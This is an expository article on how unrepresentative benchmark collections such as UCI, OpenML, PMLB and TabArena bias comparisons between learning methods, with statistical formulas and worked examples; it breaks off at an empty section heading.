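# Unrepresentative benchmark collections: how they distort comparisons between learning methods, and what can still be concluded

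## Comparing learning methods across data sets

In machine learning, a benchmark collection is a group of data sets on which researchers run competing learning methods to find out which predicts best. The collection is unrepresentative if its data sets differ from the problems researchers want to draw conclusions about in a way that changes the result. Researchers mostly use the data sets they can get, so this problem arose with decision trees in the 1990s and still arises with models that write software.

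A labelled data set contains examples and their correct answers. A bank might have ten thousand past loans, each with the borrower's income, age and debts, and a label for whether the borrower repaid. A learning method is a procedure, including tuning, that turns such examples into a predictor for new cases. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) illustrates the difference between a predictor and a method with two products. A company selling an instrument that classifies blood cells needs one accurate predictor, which it can train before the instrument ships. A company selling a mail program whose junk filter keeps learning from each user's mail has to choose a method, because the predictors will be trained only once people use the program.

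Researchers score a method on a data set by training it on some of the examples (the training examples) and checking its predictions on the rest (the test examples). Two common scores are accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions, and the AUC, which is the probability that the predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Where examples are scarce, researchers use cross-validation. They split the data set into, for example, ten parts and test on each part in turn after training on the other nine.

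The best-known source of data sets is the UCI repository at the University of California, Irvine, which held more than 100 by the mid-1990s. *OpenML Benchmarking Suites and the OpenML100* (Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2017) introduced a fixed collection of 100 classification problems. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard of the same name for methods that learn from tabular data, starting with 16 methods and 51 data sets.

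### The score table and its summaries

Comparing learning methods across data sets produces a score table, with one row per data set and one column per method. Demšar (2006) works through a small real example in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*. Both methods in it are versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. Version A tunes the minimum number of examples in a leaf (the end of a branch) on the training examples, choosing among nine values. Version B sets that minimum to zero. The scores are AUCs on 14 UCI data sets.

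| Data set | A: C4.5, tuned | B: C4.5, untuned | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult (sample) | 0.768 | 0.763 | +0.005 |
| breast cancer | 0.591 | 0.599 | −0.008 |
| breast cancer wisconsin | 0.971 | 0.954 | +0.017 |
| cmc | 0.661 | 0.628 | +0.033 |
| ionosphere | 0.888 | 0.882 | +0.006 |
| iris | 0.931 | 0.936 | −0.005 |
| liver disorders | 0.668 | 0.661 | +0.007 |
| lung cancer | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.000 |
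| lymphography | 0.838 | 0.775 | +0.063 |
| mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| primary tumor | 0.962 | 0.940 | +0.022 |
| rheum | 0.666 | 0.619 | +0.047 |
| voting | 0.981 | 0.972 | +0.009 |
| wine | 0.978 | 0.957 | +0.021 |
| **Mean** | 0.8204 | 0.8049 | +0.0155 |

The last column shows the advantage, which is the score of A minus the score of B on the same data set. (With error rates, where lower is better, the sign flips.) Scores in each column range from 0.58 to 1.00, while the advantage never exceeds 0.063. Most of the variation in this table is therefore between data sets, and very little is between methods.

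Researchers then reduce the table to one figure per method. They may take the mean score, which here is 0.820 for A and 0.805 for B. They may instead rank the methods on each data set and average the ranks. Demšar does this with two further versions of C4.5 in the table and obtains a mean rank of 2.00 for A and 3.14 for B, where 1 is best. A third option is to count wins. A wins on ten data sets, loses on two and ties on two.

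All three summaries favour tuning in this case, but they measure different things and can disagree. If method A leads method B by 10 points on one data set and trails by 1 point on four others, A's mean is 1.2 points higher, but it loses on four of the five data sets. Such disagreements also occur on real leaderboards. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared pairs of top models on ten leaderboards. On a forecasting collection of 72 data sets, scored by squared error, the model with the better mean won on only 54% of the data sets for the average pair.

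Demšar distrusts averaging accuracy across data sets, because an accuracy of 0.9 may be poor on one problem and excellent on another, and because one very good result can hide many bad ones. Many benchmarks still do it. *VTAB*, the example used in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), scores a model by its plain average accuracy over 19 image tasks. Ranking the methods on each data set avoids the problem of scale, but it discards the size of each difference, and a method's rank depends on which other methods are compared.

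TabArena's main metric is Elo, the rating system used in chess. Every data set counts as a match between every pair of methods, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to expected odds of about ten to one. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) tested how such metrics rank different patterns of performance by adding imaginary models to the TabArena results, which by then covered 27 real ones. An imaginary model that came sixth on every data set took first place on both Elo and mean rank, because every real model did badly on some data sets. Another came first on more than half of the data sets and last on the rest, and it missed the top ten on four of the five leaderboard metrics. This ordering may suit someone who wants a safe default, but it is a poor guide for someone who can try several methods on a particular problem.

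### What "A is better than B" asserts

Most people who compare learning methods on data sets such as iris and lymphography mainly want to know how the methods will do on other problems. The last of Dietterich's nine statistical questions about learning methods is which of two methods will produce more accurate predictors on new domains, given their results on several old ones. He calls this perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in the field, but his paper focuses on the easier problem of comparing two methods on a single small data set.

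An exact version of the ninth question needs a target population: the learning problems about which the comparison makes a claim, each kind with the frequency at which it occurs. Write $\delta(d)$ for the true advantage of A on data set $d$, that is, the value that unlimited test examples and many training samples of the same size would give. The average advantage over the target population $P$ is then

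$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P}\,[\delta(d)].$$

The frequencies are part of the definition. Two populations with the same kinds of problem in different proportions can have different values of $\Delta$, even values with opposite signs.

In *A Statistical Framework for Hypothesis Testing in Real Data Comparison Studies*, Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues (2013) treat picking a data set as two draws. The first fixes a probability distribution and a sample size (leukaemia patients and 38 of them, say), and the second produces the actual examples. They argue that authors who write the stock sentence "our method performed better than existing methods on real data sets" are in effect claiming that the new method has lower expected error over both draws. Boulesteix and colleagues add that most authors never state this hypothesis and many never test it.

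A claim based on mean ranks or win counts is about a slightly different quantity, such as the probability that A beats B on a new problem. That quantity is also defined over a population of problems, so everything below applies to it.

### Two sources of uncertainty

The mean advantage in a score table can miss $\Delta$ for two reasons.

Noise within each data set is one source of uncertainty in these comparisons. The test examples are finite, so a method's score depends partly on which examples were drawn. Dietterich adds three other causes: the particular training examples, random steps inside the method (such as a neural network's starting weights) and wrong labels in the test data. More test examples and repeated training reduce most of this noise.

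The mean advantage of one method over another also depends on the choice of data sets. The advantage differs from problem to problem, so a different handful of data sets would have given a different mean, even if the advantage on each had been measured perfectly.

Suppose that A's advantages over B in accuracy on five data sets are +4, +3, +2, −1 and −3 percentage points, with a mean of +1, and that exactly one of the two predictors is right on a fifth of the test examples. With 1,000 test examples per data set, each advantage has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of about 1.4 points. With a million per data set, the standard error falls to 0.045 points for each advantage and 0.02 for their mean. It is then almost certain that A's predictors lead by about one point on average on these five data sets. But the five advantages still have a standard deviation of 2.9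 points. If the data sets are a random draw from the target population, the mean has a standard error of 2.9/√5, or 1.3 points, as an estimate of $\Delta$. The 95% interval runs from −2.6 to +4.6 points, so B may well be the better method.

Boulesteix and colleagues derive the general rule. The variance of a measured advantage is the sum of two parts: $\tau^2$, the variance of the true advantage across data sets, and $\sigma^2$, the average noise variance within a data set. For the mean over $J$ independently drawn data sets,

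$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{\delta}) = \frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}{J}.$$

Adding test examples reduces only $\sigma^2$. In the example, going from 1,000 to a million test examples per data set lowers the standard error from 1.45 to 1.30 points. Going from five data sets to ten, with 1,000 test examples in each, lowers it from 1.45 to about 1.0.

The spread across data sets is often large in practice. Boulesteix and colleagues ran four variants of one classifier on 50 data sets of gene activity. Selecting 500 variables lowered the error rate by 3.8 points on average compared with using all of them, and selecting only 10 lowered it by 3.6 points. The two gains look alike, but the first had a standard deviation of 6 points across data sets and the second a standard deviation of 10, so the evidence for the second is a good deal weaker. (Both figures include some noise from within the data sets.)

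This is why Demšar insists that the sample size in such a comparison is the number of data sets, not the number of test examples. Erickson and colleagues trained about 25 million models for the first version of TabArena, which took about 15 years of computing time. But they used 51 data sets, so their sample size for estimating how the methods would do on new problems was 51. Tschalzev and colleagues similarly object to counting every cross-validation fold (each split into training and test examples) as a separate result, because this treats each fold as an independent data set.

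Careful recent work separates uncertainty about the choice of data sets or tasks from variation in results on the same ones. *Thinking in Depth* (2026), which proposes a new model for tables, averages ranks within each TabArena data set first and then gives every data set equal weight. It computes its intervals by resampling whole data sets 200 times. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tests coding agents on 100 programming tasks, with five runs per task. It reports separately how far a score would move on a different but equally reasonable set of tasks and how much the agent varies from run to run on the same tasks.

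### Three claims that authors run together

The claim that learning method A beats learning method B can mean that A did better on the data sets tested, that it does better on similar problems, or that it does better on problems in general.

The claim about these data sets describes how the learning methods performed on them. Noise within the data sets is the only source of doubt about it, and enough computing and test data can resolve that doubt.

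A claim about "problems like these" is a claim about $\Delta$, and it has no definite meaning until someone specifies which problems count. Erickson and colleagues specify this for the first version of TabArena, which covers classification and regression on tables with 500 to 250,000 training examples, where the rows are independent draws from one distribution. It excludes data that change over time. Readers can therefore at least ask whether the 51 data sets resemble this target population. The standard error across data sets measures the uncertainty in the estimate of $\Delta$, but it is valid only if the data sets were drawn almost at random from the target population. Otherwise, a confidence interval based on it may be narrow and centred on the wrong value.

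The claim about problems in general is the hardest to defend. No method can perform best on every conceivable distribution of data, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Its practical importance is debatable, since real problems are a small and orderly subset of the conceivable ones. But a general claim about real problems needs a list of them to define the population, and no such list exists.

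Authors often claim that a method is better in general when they have evidence only for the data sets they tested. Oh notes that the share of papers at major AI conferences with "state-of-the-art" in the abstract frequently exceeds 30%. In more than half of his comparisons between top models, the model with the better mean failed at least one of three lenient checks: that its lead was not tiny relative to the lead's variation across tasks, that it won on more than 60% of the tasks, and that it kept its lead when any fifth of the tasks was removed. Some of these failures may reflect that different models suit different tasks, a question Oh leaves open. Either way, the better mean alone did not support a general claim in these comparisons.

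*On Comparing Classifiers* (Salzberg, 1997) is an early statement of the problem. Salzberg wrote that researchers commonly ran two or more classifiers on some data sets from the UCI repository and presented any significant difference as an important difference between the methods. He objected that a sample supports conclusions only about the population it was drawn from. Even data sets chosen at random from the repository would therefore support conclusions only about the repository. Broader conclusions would require knowing that the repository represents some larger population of problems, and Salzberg thought the evidence suggested that it did not. Many UCI data sets were easy. Perceptrons, which separate classes with a straight boundary, did so well in one comparison that many of the problems may have been close to linearly separable.

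Salzberg's further worry was that researchers who know the repository well will design methods for problems they have met in it, such as missing values, that may not matter elsewhere. He also worried that nobody can properly replicate a result, because replication requires a fresh sample from the population and a fixed repository always supplies the same data sets. He still wanted the repository to exist so that researchers could check published results and give new ideas a first trial. But the procedure he recommended is a careful test on a single data set that the author picks to show the new method's strengths, which helps support claims about the data tested but not wider claims.

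Later writers on the statistics of such comparisons mostly set the objection aside. Demšar treats the results on several data sets as "a sample of independent measurements" and turns to the choice of test without asking what population the sample comes from. Boulesteix and colleagues address that question. For simplicity, they assume that the data sets are drawn at random from the area of application, but they concede that in practice a researcher may take them from a favourite database, which may hold too many small data sets or too many on one disease.

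## What a benchmark collection could be representative of

Researchers seldom choose benchmark data sets at random, so the average advantage across a real collection is a good estimate of $\Delta$ only if the collection happens to be representative of the target population.

For a given pair of methods, a collection of $J$ data sets is representative of a target population if the average true advantage over the collection is close to the average over the population:

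$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\delta(d_j)\approx\Delta.$$

Comparing methods A and B by their mean performance requires that the mean difference between them be about the same in the collection as in the population of data sets. Comparing them by wins requires that A beat B on about the same share of data sets in both. Whether a collection is representative therefore depends on the methods as well as the data. For example, a collection may be representative for comparing two decision-tree programs but not for comparing decision trees with neural networks.

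### Large, diverse, difficult and random collections

People often call a collection representative when they mean that it is large, diverse, difficult or randomly drawn. A small example shows how these properties differ. Suppose that 80% of the problems in the target population are small tables, on which A trails B by 1 point, and 20% are large tables, on which A leads by 3 points. Then $\Delta$ is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2 points, so B is slightly better on average.

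On a collection of 1,000 large tables, A leads by 3 points, an estimate that is very precise but has the wrong sign. On a collection with equal numbers of small and large tables, which is as diverse as this population allows, A still leads by 1 point. On a collection of four small tables and one large one, picked by hand, the difference is exactly −0.2 points.

Random drawing does not guarantee a good collection. If researchers draw five data sets at random from this population, they have a 33% chance of getting no large table and a 26% chance of getting two or more, which is enough to put A ahead. But random drawing lets them calculate how far off the average is likely to be, which they cannot do for a hand-picked collection.

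Representativeness concerns the gaps between methods' scores, whereas difficulty concerns how well the methods score overall. In *PMLB*, Olson, La Cava and colleagues (2017) ran 13 methods on 165 data sets, including simulated genetic data so noisy that no method did well. Such difficult data sets show little about how the methods differ. A difficult collection is also unrepresentative of any field whose problems are mostly easy.

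Researchers usually judge diversity by visible properties such as the number of examples, but collections with similar properties can differ greatly in the advantage of one method over another. In *Data complexity in supervised learning*, Macià Antolínez (2011) made 308 two-class problems from 88 data sets and built three collections of 20 so that each would have a different winner. The collections covered similar ranges of size and number of variables. Nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples, won on the first. Random forests, in which many decision trees vote, won on the second, and a support vector machine, which separates the classes with the widest possible margin, won on the third. The winner's mean rank was about 1.3 each time, and the losers' about 2.3. If the methods were equally good, the chance of such differences would be below one in a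 thousand according to a standard test, but that test assumes that nobody chose the data sets based on the results. All three collections look diverse, yet at most one of them can have the right winner for any given population.

### How the main collections came about

Every collection has a rule, stated or unstated, for which data sets it includes. The rule for the UCI repository has always been loose. David Aha and fellow graduate students created it in 1987 as a file archive, according to a library guide from Salisbury University, and it grew with whatever researchers contributed. It listed 165 classification data sets in March 2013, when Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014) collected data for *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* It now holds more than 600 data sets of all kinds, including 109 on health and medicine, according to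 *Characterizing Publicly Available Tabular Health Data Sets for Responsible Machine Learning* (Oliveira and Soares, 2025).

Most researchers use only a small part of the UCI repository. Macià Antolínez reviewed 215 papers on classification from 2008 to 2010, taken from one journal and one conference. About 64% used the repository. The iris data set appeared in 40 papers, and wine and ionosphere in 39 each. Papers that used UCI data used eight data sets on average, and only five of the 215 papers used more than 30 from any source. She found no evident reason for the popularity of particular data sets beyond convenience and the wish to compare results with earlier papers.

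PMLB, the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, combines data sets from UCI, the competition site Kaggle and other collections. Olson and colleagues converted them to one format, left out every data set with missing values and removed classes with fewer than ten examples. The first release covered only classification. It included real data, simulations and artificial puzzles, such as deciding whether a binary string has an odd or even number of ones.

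OpenML is a public platform for sharing data sets and results. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues counted 86 data sets in an early version, all but seven of them from UCI. The platform later grew well beyond that, and Bischl and colleagues selected the OpenML100 from it. They kept classification problems with 500 to 100,000 examples and at most 5,000 variables, and excluded problems in which one class is very rare.

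These rules make experiments easier to run, but they also exclude whole types of problem. A bank's fraud-detection data, for example, may have one fraudulent payment in a thousand and many incomplete records. The OpenML100's rule on rare classes would exclude such data, and so would PMLB's rule on missing values.

### What audits of the collections found

The audit closest to the definition above is also the most favourable to UCI. In *Is the UCI Repository Useful for Data Mining?*, Soares (2003) compared the distribution of methods' relative performance on repository data sets with the distribution on data from real applications. He argued that if the two differed, most of what researchers had learned from the repository about relative performance would be useless, but he found no sign of a difference. He also adapted the test to look for signs that developers had fitted their tools to the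 repository, and found none.

Soares was right to compare relative performance, because odd data sets do not distort a comparison if one method's advantage over another is distributed on them as it is in practice. But when the samples are small, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose method A wins on 60% of repository data sets and 40% of those from real applications. With 20 data sets of each kind, the difference of 20 points has a standard error of about 15 points, so a test would usually miss it. The data sets from real applications are also a sample, and organisations that share their data may not be typical.

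In *Towards UCI+*, Macià and Bernadó-Mansilla (2014) examined the type, difficulty and use of UCI data sets. They argued that claims that one method was superior to others rested on unsupported assumptions, starting with the choice of data. They recommended a new repository containing a complete and representative sample of real problems, with a description of each one's properties, and some artificial problems.

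It is hard to audit how difficult real data sets are because nobody knows the highest accuracy that each one allows. An error rate of 30% may come from weak methods or from labels that the variables cannot predict. Macià Antolínez therefore used measures of the boundary between the classes. One is the share of examples that lie on the boundary, which is high when the classes are mixed together.

Olson and colleagues grouped the PMLB data sets by properties such as size, number of classes and class balance. Most fell into two large groups, which differed mainly in whether the problem had two classes or more than two. One data set with nearly 500,000 examples formed its own group. At least one method reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 0.9 or more on 87 of the 165 data sets. All 13 methods scored about the same on a fairly large share of the data sets.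 Olson and colleagues concluded that existing benchmarks lack the diversity to compare methods properly.

Muñoz, Villanova and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Instance spaces for machine learning classification* by mapping 235 data sets, 210 of them from UCI. They described each data set by ten properties related to difficulty and placed similar data sets close together in two dimensions. Across more than half of the mapped area, most of the ten methods they ran had error rates of at most 20%. Very different methods, such as nearest neighbours and random forests, performed alike on most data sets. The researchers then added 247 OpenML data sets of similar size. A large portion landed in areas that the original data sets already covered, although some filled an empty corner.

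Both audits measured diversity, so they don't establish whether the collections are representative. An empty region of the map may correspond to problems that practitioners meet every day or to problems that nobody has. If methods also tie on most problems in practice, a collection full of ties is representative. Muñoz and colleagues proposed generating artificial data sets to fill the gaps. This would help show where each method fails, but it could make the average advantage of one method over another less representative.

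Jamain and Hand (2009), in *Where are the large and difficult datasets?*, found few data sets that were both large and difficult, a gap that probably sets benchmark collections apart from practice. They gathered 5,203 published error rates on 146 data sets, 101 of them available from UCI. The odds of an error roughly halved with each tenfold increase in data set size. More training examples do reduce errors on a given problem, but the decline across data sets was about five to ten times as steep as in their simulations of single problems.

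None of the explanations tested in the paper, including the way researchers had estimated the error rates, accounted for the pattern. The paper suggests that it comes from how people build data sets. A scientist who gets poor results from the first few examples will often add variables, change the problem or give up, which acts as an unwritten inclusion rule and keeps most large and difficult data sets out of repositories. This explanation is a plausible conjecture, and if it is right, published collections will be easier than the problems people start out with.

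Recent data sets can also be unrepresentative. Oliveira and Soares examined 15 of the most viewed health data sets on UCI. Eight had no missing values, which would be unusual for raw hospital records, and several had very unequal numbers of patients from different racial groups.

### The study of 179 classifiers

Fernández-Delgado and colleagues knew the criticism that hand-picked data sets can bias a comparison, so they used the whole repository. They ran 179 methods from 17 families on 121 data sets, aiming for conclusions "not dependent on the data set collection".

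The collection left out 57 of the 165 classification data sets on the UCI list. The authors dropped 25 because they were too large for the software, 27 because they were not in the usual format and five for other reasons. They added four data sets of their own about fish eggs, which made 112. The other nine of the 121 problems came from using some data sets more than once with different labels. One small data set about bridges in Pittsburgh supplied five problems, because the authors predicted five different properties of the same bridges. It therefore counts five times as much in the averages as a data set used once, such as the one about iris flowers.

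On average, the best random forest reached 94.1% of the highest accuracy that any method achieved on each data set. The best support vector machine reached 92.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The paper nevertheless called random forests clearly the best family, partly because they took three of the top five places.

*Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?* (Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey, 2016) disputes this conclusion. Its first objection is that the tests on 102 of the data sets did not use only held-out data, meaning examples that play no part in training or tuning. Each method was tuned by its accuracy on half of the examples and then tested on examples from the whole data set, so about half of the test examples had already influenced the settings. This inflates the scores of methods that have settings to tune.

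The second objection was that the original study left crashes out of each method's average accuracy. Methods had crashed in 449 of the 21,659 combinations of method and data set. Wainberg and colleagues recalculated the averages for the top eight methods, using only the data sets that all eight could run. A neural network then came first with 81.84%, negligibly ahead of the best random forest with 81.78%. That network had crashed on seven data sets, more than any of the other seven methods.

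They also pointed out that the original study's tests showed no significant difference between the top random forest and the other methods in the top eight. Against the best support vector machine, the random forest gained a total of 220.4 accuracy points on the data sets where it was ahead and lost 219.6 where it was behind. Its mean advantage over the 119 data sets was 0.007 points. The three random forests in the top five were the same program with different settings.

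Only some of the study's faults concern the collection. Wainberg and colleagues did not raise the last two faults in the table below.

| Fault | What it affects | Does it concern the collection? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on test examples | The scores on each data set | No |
| Leaving out failed runs | Which data sets enter each method's average | Partly |
| Treating an insignificant lead as a win | The conclusion from the scores | No |
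| Counting one program three times | The ranking of families | No, it concerns the choice of methods |
| Dropping large data sets | Which problems the study covers | Yes |
| Reusing one data set with several labels | The weight of each problem | Yes |

Correcting the first four faults would produce a sounder ranking on the same 121 data sets, but the ranking would still depend on the collection. Using an entire repository prevents authors from picking the data sets that suit them, but its contents still depend on what other people chose to contribute. Salzberg's objection therefore applies to the complete repository as much as to a few data sets from it.

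### Is there a population to represent?

A more radical objection is that benchmark collections have nothing to be representative of, because there is no list of real learning problems to sample from. Jamain and Hand remark that people probably apply classification methods millions of times a day, and that one could treat all these applications as the sample space. But even counting them would require arbitrary decisions. For example, a junk filter that learns separately from each of a million users could count as one problem or a million. On this view, a comparison shows only how the methods performed on the data sets tested.

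Taking every possible problem as the population, with equal weights, does not help to compare methods, because all methods then have the same average accuracy on inputs outside the training data. David Wolpert published this result, the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1996. Suppose there are four possible inputs, each with the label 0 or 1, and the training examples reveal the labels of two. The other two labels could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. A method that predicts 00 gets two, one, one and zero labels right in these four cases, an average of one. A method that predicts 01 gets one, two, zero and one right, which is also an average of one. The other two predictions give the same average, so no method does better than tossing a coin.

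The general theorem likewise gives every possible labelling equal weight and scores methods only on inputs outside the training examples. Under these conditions, $\Delta$ is zero for every pair of methods.

In *An Empirical Overview of the No Free Lunch Theorem*, Gómez and Rojas (2016) nevertheless found clear differences in average accuracy between eight methods on six UCI data sets. They explain this by arguing that real problems form a subgroup with some shared structure. For example, the same inputs usually have the same label, and a few variables often contain most of the information. Six data sets are too few to establish which methods do best in this subgroup, but there is little doubt that such structure exists.

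Macià Antolínez built her three collections so that each of the three methods won one of them, which naturally led to a near tie over all 60 data sets, with mean ranks between 1.98 and 2.02. She reads too much into this tie when she presents the collections as an empirical demonstration of the theorem.

The theorem supports the best reply to the objection. Since equal weights make every comparison a tie, anyone who claims that A is better must have a narrower population in mind, and readers can ask which one. Once that population is specified, the claim has a definite meaning, even without a list of the population's members. Doctors can likewise claim that a drug helps adults with high blood pressure, including future patients whom nobody could list today. But without a list, researchers cannot draw a simple random sample, so they lose the usual justification for the standard error.

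In some cases, all the relevant problems can be listed. For example, a bank could list all the prediction problems for which it uses machine learning and draw a sample from them. Results on that sample would then support a claim about that bank.

Defining a restricted population requires stating how common each kind of problem is, as well as setting limits on size and type. The limits that Erickson and colleagues set for TabArena determine only which problems count. In the example of small and large tables, A trails by 0.2 points if large tables make up 20% of the population and leads by 0.2 points if they make up 30%, so two readers who agree on which problems belong can still need different methods.

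### Benchmarks of general ability

Benchmarks that claim to measure general ability are a hard test for this reply. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) examines two influential ones, ImageNet and GLUE. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that its creators described as covering the image world more comprehensively than any other. It had 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as the most popular earlier benchmarks. GLUE is a set of English-language tasks that its creators presented as a test of general-purpose language understanding.

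"The image world" and "language understanding" are not restricted populations, because neither phrase specifies which tasks count or how much each one matters. Adding more photographs does not settle either point. Raji and colleagues argue that a genuine test of general ability would select its tasks systematically or derive them from a theory of that ability. They think the tasks in these benchmarks are more like "samples of convenience", which teams built from whatever was easily available. They make the same complaint about UCI, citing the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that the long effort to build better iris and mushroom classifiers seemed to have had no effect on botany or mycology.

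A narrower defence of GLUE, as a test of transfer between tasks, is more convincing. People who know a language can use it for any task that involves it, so it makes sense to test whether a model can apply what it learned in one task to others. Raji and colleagues accept that this kind of transfer may be well defined. Good results on GLUE are then evidence of transfer between English tasks like those in the benchmark.

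If one method wins on every kind of task, the claim that it is better in general holds regardless of how frequent each kind is. But showing this requires evidence about every kind, and a convenience sample may omit some of them.

Early benchmarks for speech recognition and machine translation largely avoided this difficulty because their creators began with a specific practical task. To check whether test recordings resemble the speech a dictation program will receive, researchers can collect some of that speech and compare the two.

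## How the make-up of a collection favours a method

Every collection holds too many problems of some kinds and too few of others. This distorts a comparison between two methods only if the overrepresented problems suit one method better than the other. A short formula gives the size of the distortion.

### The size of the bias

Suppose that a problem $d$ in the target population enters the collection with probability $p(d)$. This probability may be high for a small public table that anyone can download and close to zero for a bank's fraud records. As before, $\delta(d)$ is the true advantage of A over B on $d$, and $\Delta$ is its average over the population. Inside the collection, each kind of problem counts in proportion to its chance of getting in, so the expected advantage there is

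$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p\,\delta]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}.$$

The covariance of $p$ and $\delta$ is $\mathbb{E}[p\,\delta]-\mathbb{E}[p]\,\Delta$. Dividing it by $\mathbb{E}[p]$ gives the bias, which is the expected advantage in the collection minus the advantage in the population:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p\,\delta]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}-\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,\delta)}{\mathbb{E}[p]}=\rho\cdot\frac{\sigma_p}{\mathbb{E}[p]}\cdot\sigma_\delta .$$

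Here $\rho$ is the correlation between $p$ and $\delta$ across the population, and $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_\delta$ are their standard deviations.

The comparison is biased only if the advantage varies between data sets and a problem's chance of inclusion is related to the advantage. If A leads by one point on every problem, any collection gives the right answer. An unusual inclusion rule is also harmless if it is unrelated to the advantage. For example, a repository that accepts only tables with English column names probably does not bias a comparison of two decision-tree programs.

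In the following example, both conditions hold.

| | Advantage of A | Share of population | Chance of entering | Share of collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | +3 points | 30% | 28% | 80% |
| Type 2 | −2 points | 70% | 3% | 20% |

The true average is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.5 points, so B is better. In the collection, the average is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = +2.0 points, so A appears better. The formula gives the same 2.5-point gap between these averages when the covariance, 0.2625, is divided by the average chance of entering, 0.105. Counting wins also wrongly favours A, which wins on 30% of the population but 80% of the collection. A has the higher average whenever type 1 makes up more than 40% of the data sets.

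The number of data sets does not appear in the formula, so adding more under the same inclusion rule does not reduce the bias. Doubling both chances of inclusion would not reduce it either, because only their ratio affects the result.

The usual assumption that data sets are drawn at random rules out bias from the make-up of a collection. For example, in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, Painsky (2026) estimates each method's chance of winning on a future data set by treating the rankings on different data sets as independent draws from one distribution. If data sets were included selectively, those in the collection may still be independent and identically distributed, but a future data set from the target population will come from a different distribution.

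### Inclusion rules that create the relation

Most inclusion rules create a bias because they select datasets by some property, such as size, that affects methods differently, even though the rules don't refer to methods. Many examples come from a long dispute over whether boosted trees or neural networks predict better from tables. A boosted-tree program builds many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The best-known are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

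**Small size.** *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023) compares 19 methods on 176 classification data sets. It gives mean ranks for 98 of these, leaving out data sets on which several methods ran out of time or memory, and also for the 57 data sets with at most 1,250 examples. The table shows the results for XGBoost and for ResNet, a neural network. The middle row is calculated from the other two, assuming that the 57 small data sets are all among the 98.

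| Data sets | XGBoost, mean rank | ResNet, mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| 57 small ones | 8.30 | 6.75 |
| The other 41 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| All 98 | 6.87 | 7.65 |

XGBoost has the better mean rank overall, but ResNet does better on small data sets, which make up 58% of the collection's 98. If that share rose moderately, to above about 72%, and the ranks within each group stayed the same, ResNet would have the better mean rank. Size limits can change this share, and they are among the most common inclusion rules, often for practical reasons such as limited computing power.

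In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared trees and neural networks on tables with only numeric columns and on tables that also had categories, such as a customer's occupation. Trees won on both, but their lead was narrower on the numeric tables. Including only numeric tables in that comparison would therefore have favoured the neural networks, although trees would still have won.

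**Removal of easy data sets.** Grinsztajn and colleagues dropped a data set if a linear model scored within 5% of both an untuned ResNet and an untuned boosted-tree program, reasoning that all three were then probably near the best achievable score. But if the tree program and the network both score about the same as the linear model, they usually score about the same as each other, so the rule removes near-ties. If method A leads by two points on half of all problems and ties on the other half, its average lead is one point, and removing the ties doubles it. A still leads, so the rule mainly exaggerates how much the choice between trees and networks matters, and is less misleading about which is better.

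The effect on the linear model is worse, because the rule removes exactly the data sets on which that model keeps up with the other methods. McElfresh and colleagues used a similar rule to assemble TabZilla, a suite of 36 hard data sets. They looked for data sets on which no simple baseline wins and most methods fall well short of the best score. Simple baselines will look worse on this suite than in practice, because the rule excludes the data sets on which they win.

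Leaving out data sets on which one method scores near the maximum tends to favour its rivals. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) describes TabBench-Indus, a collection of 54 business problems that leaves out data sets on which boosted trees already score close to the maximum. Where trees reach 99%, a rival can beat them by at most one point but can trail by many, so the rule tends to remove the trees' best results. Suppose trees score 99% and a rival 97% on half of all problems, while trees score 80% and the rival 81% on the other half. Trees lead by half a point on average, but if the first half is removed, the rival leads by one point.

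The rule probably did not decide which family leads here, though it may have widened the gap. CatBoost, the only single tree-based program on the company's leaderboards, missed the top ten of 15 models on TabBench-Indus, but it also missed the top ten on the company's broader collection of 124 data sets, which has no such rule.

A collection can also be unrepresentative because of how its creators split the tables into training and test examples. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two people who use the same payment records. Alice wants to find past frauds for an investigation, so a random split imitates her task well. Bob wants to stop frauds as they happen, so he should train on older payments and test on newer ones. A random split would lead him to overrate methods that exploit information from the test period, because that information will not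 be available when he uses them.

Some tables need a grouped split, which keeps all examples from one hospital or customer together in either the training set or the test set. Purucker and colleagues ranked methods on two such data sets with both grouped and random splits. The correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was only 0.49 on one data set and 0.60 on the other, so about a quarter of the pairs of methods switched order on the first and a fifth on the second. This shows that the split can change the ranking even when the table stays the same, though two data sets can't show how large the effect usually is.

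### The dispute over trees and neural networks

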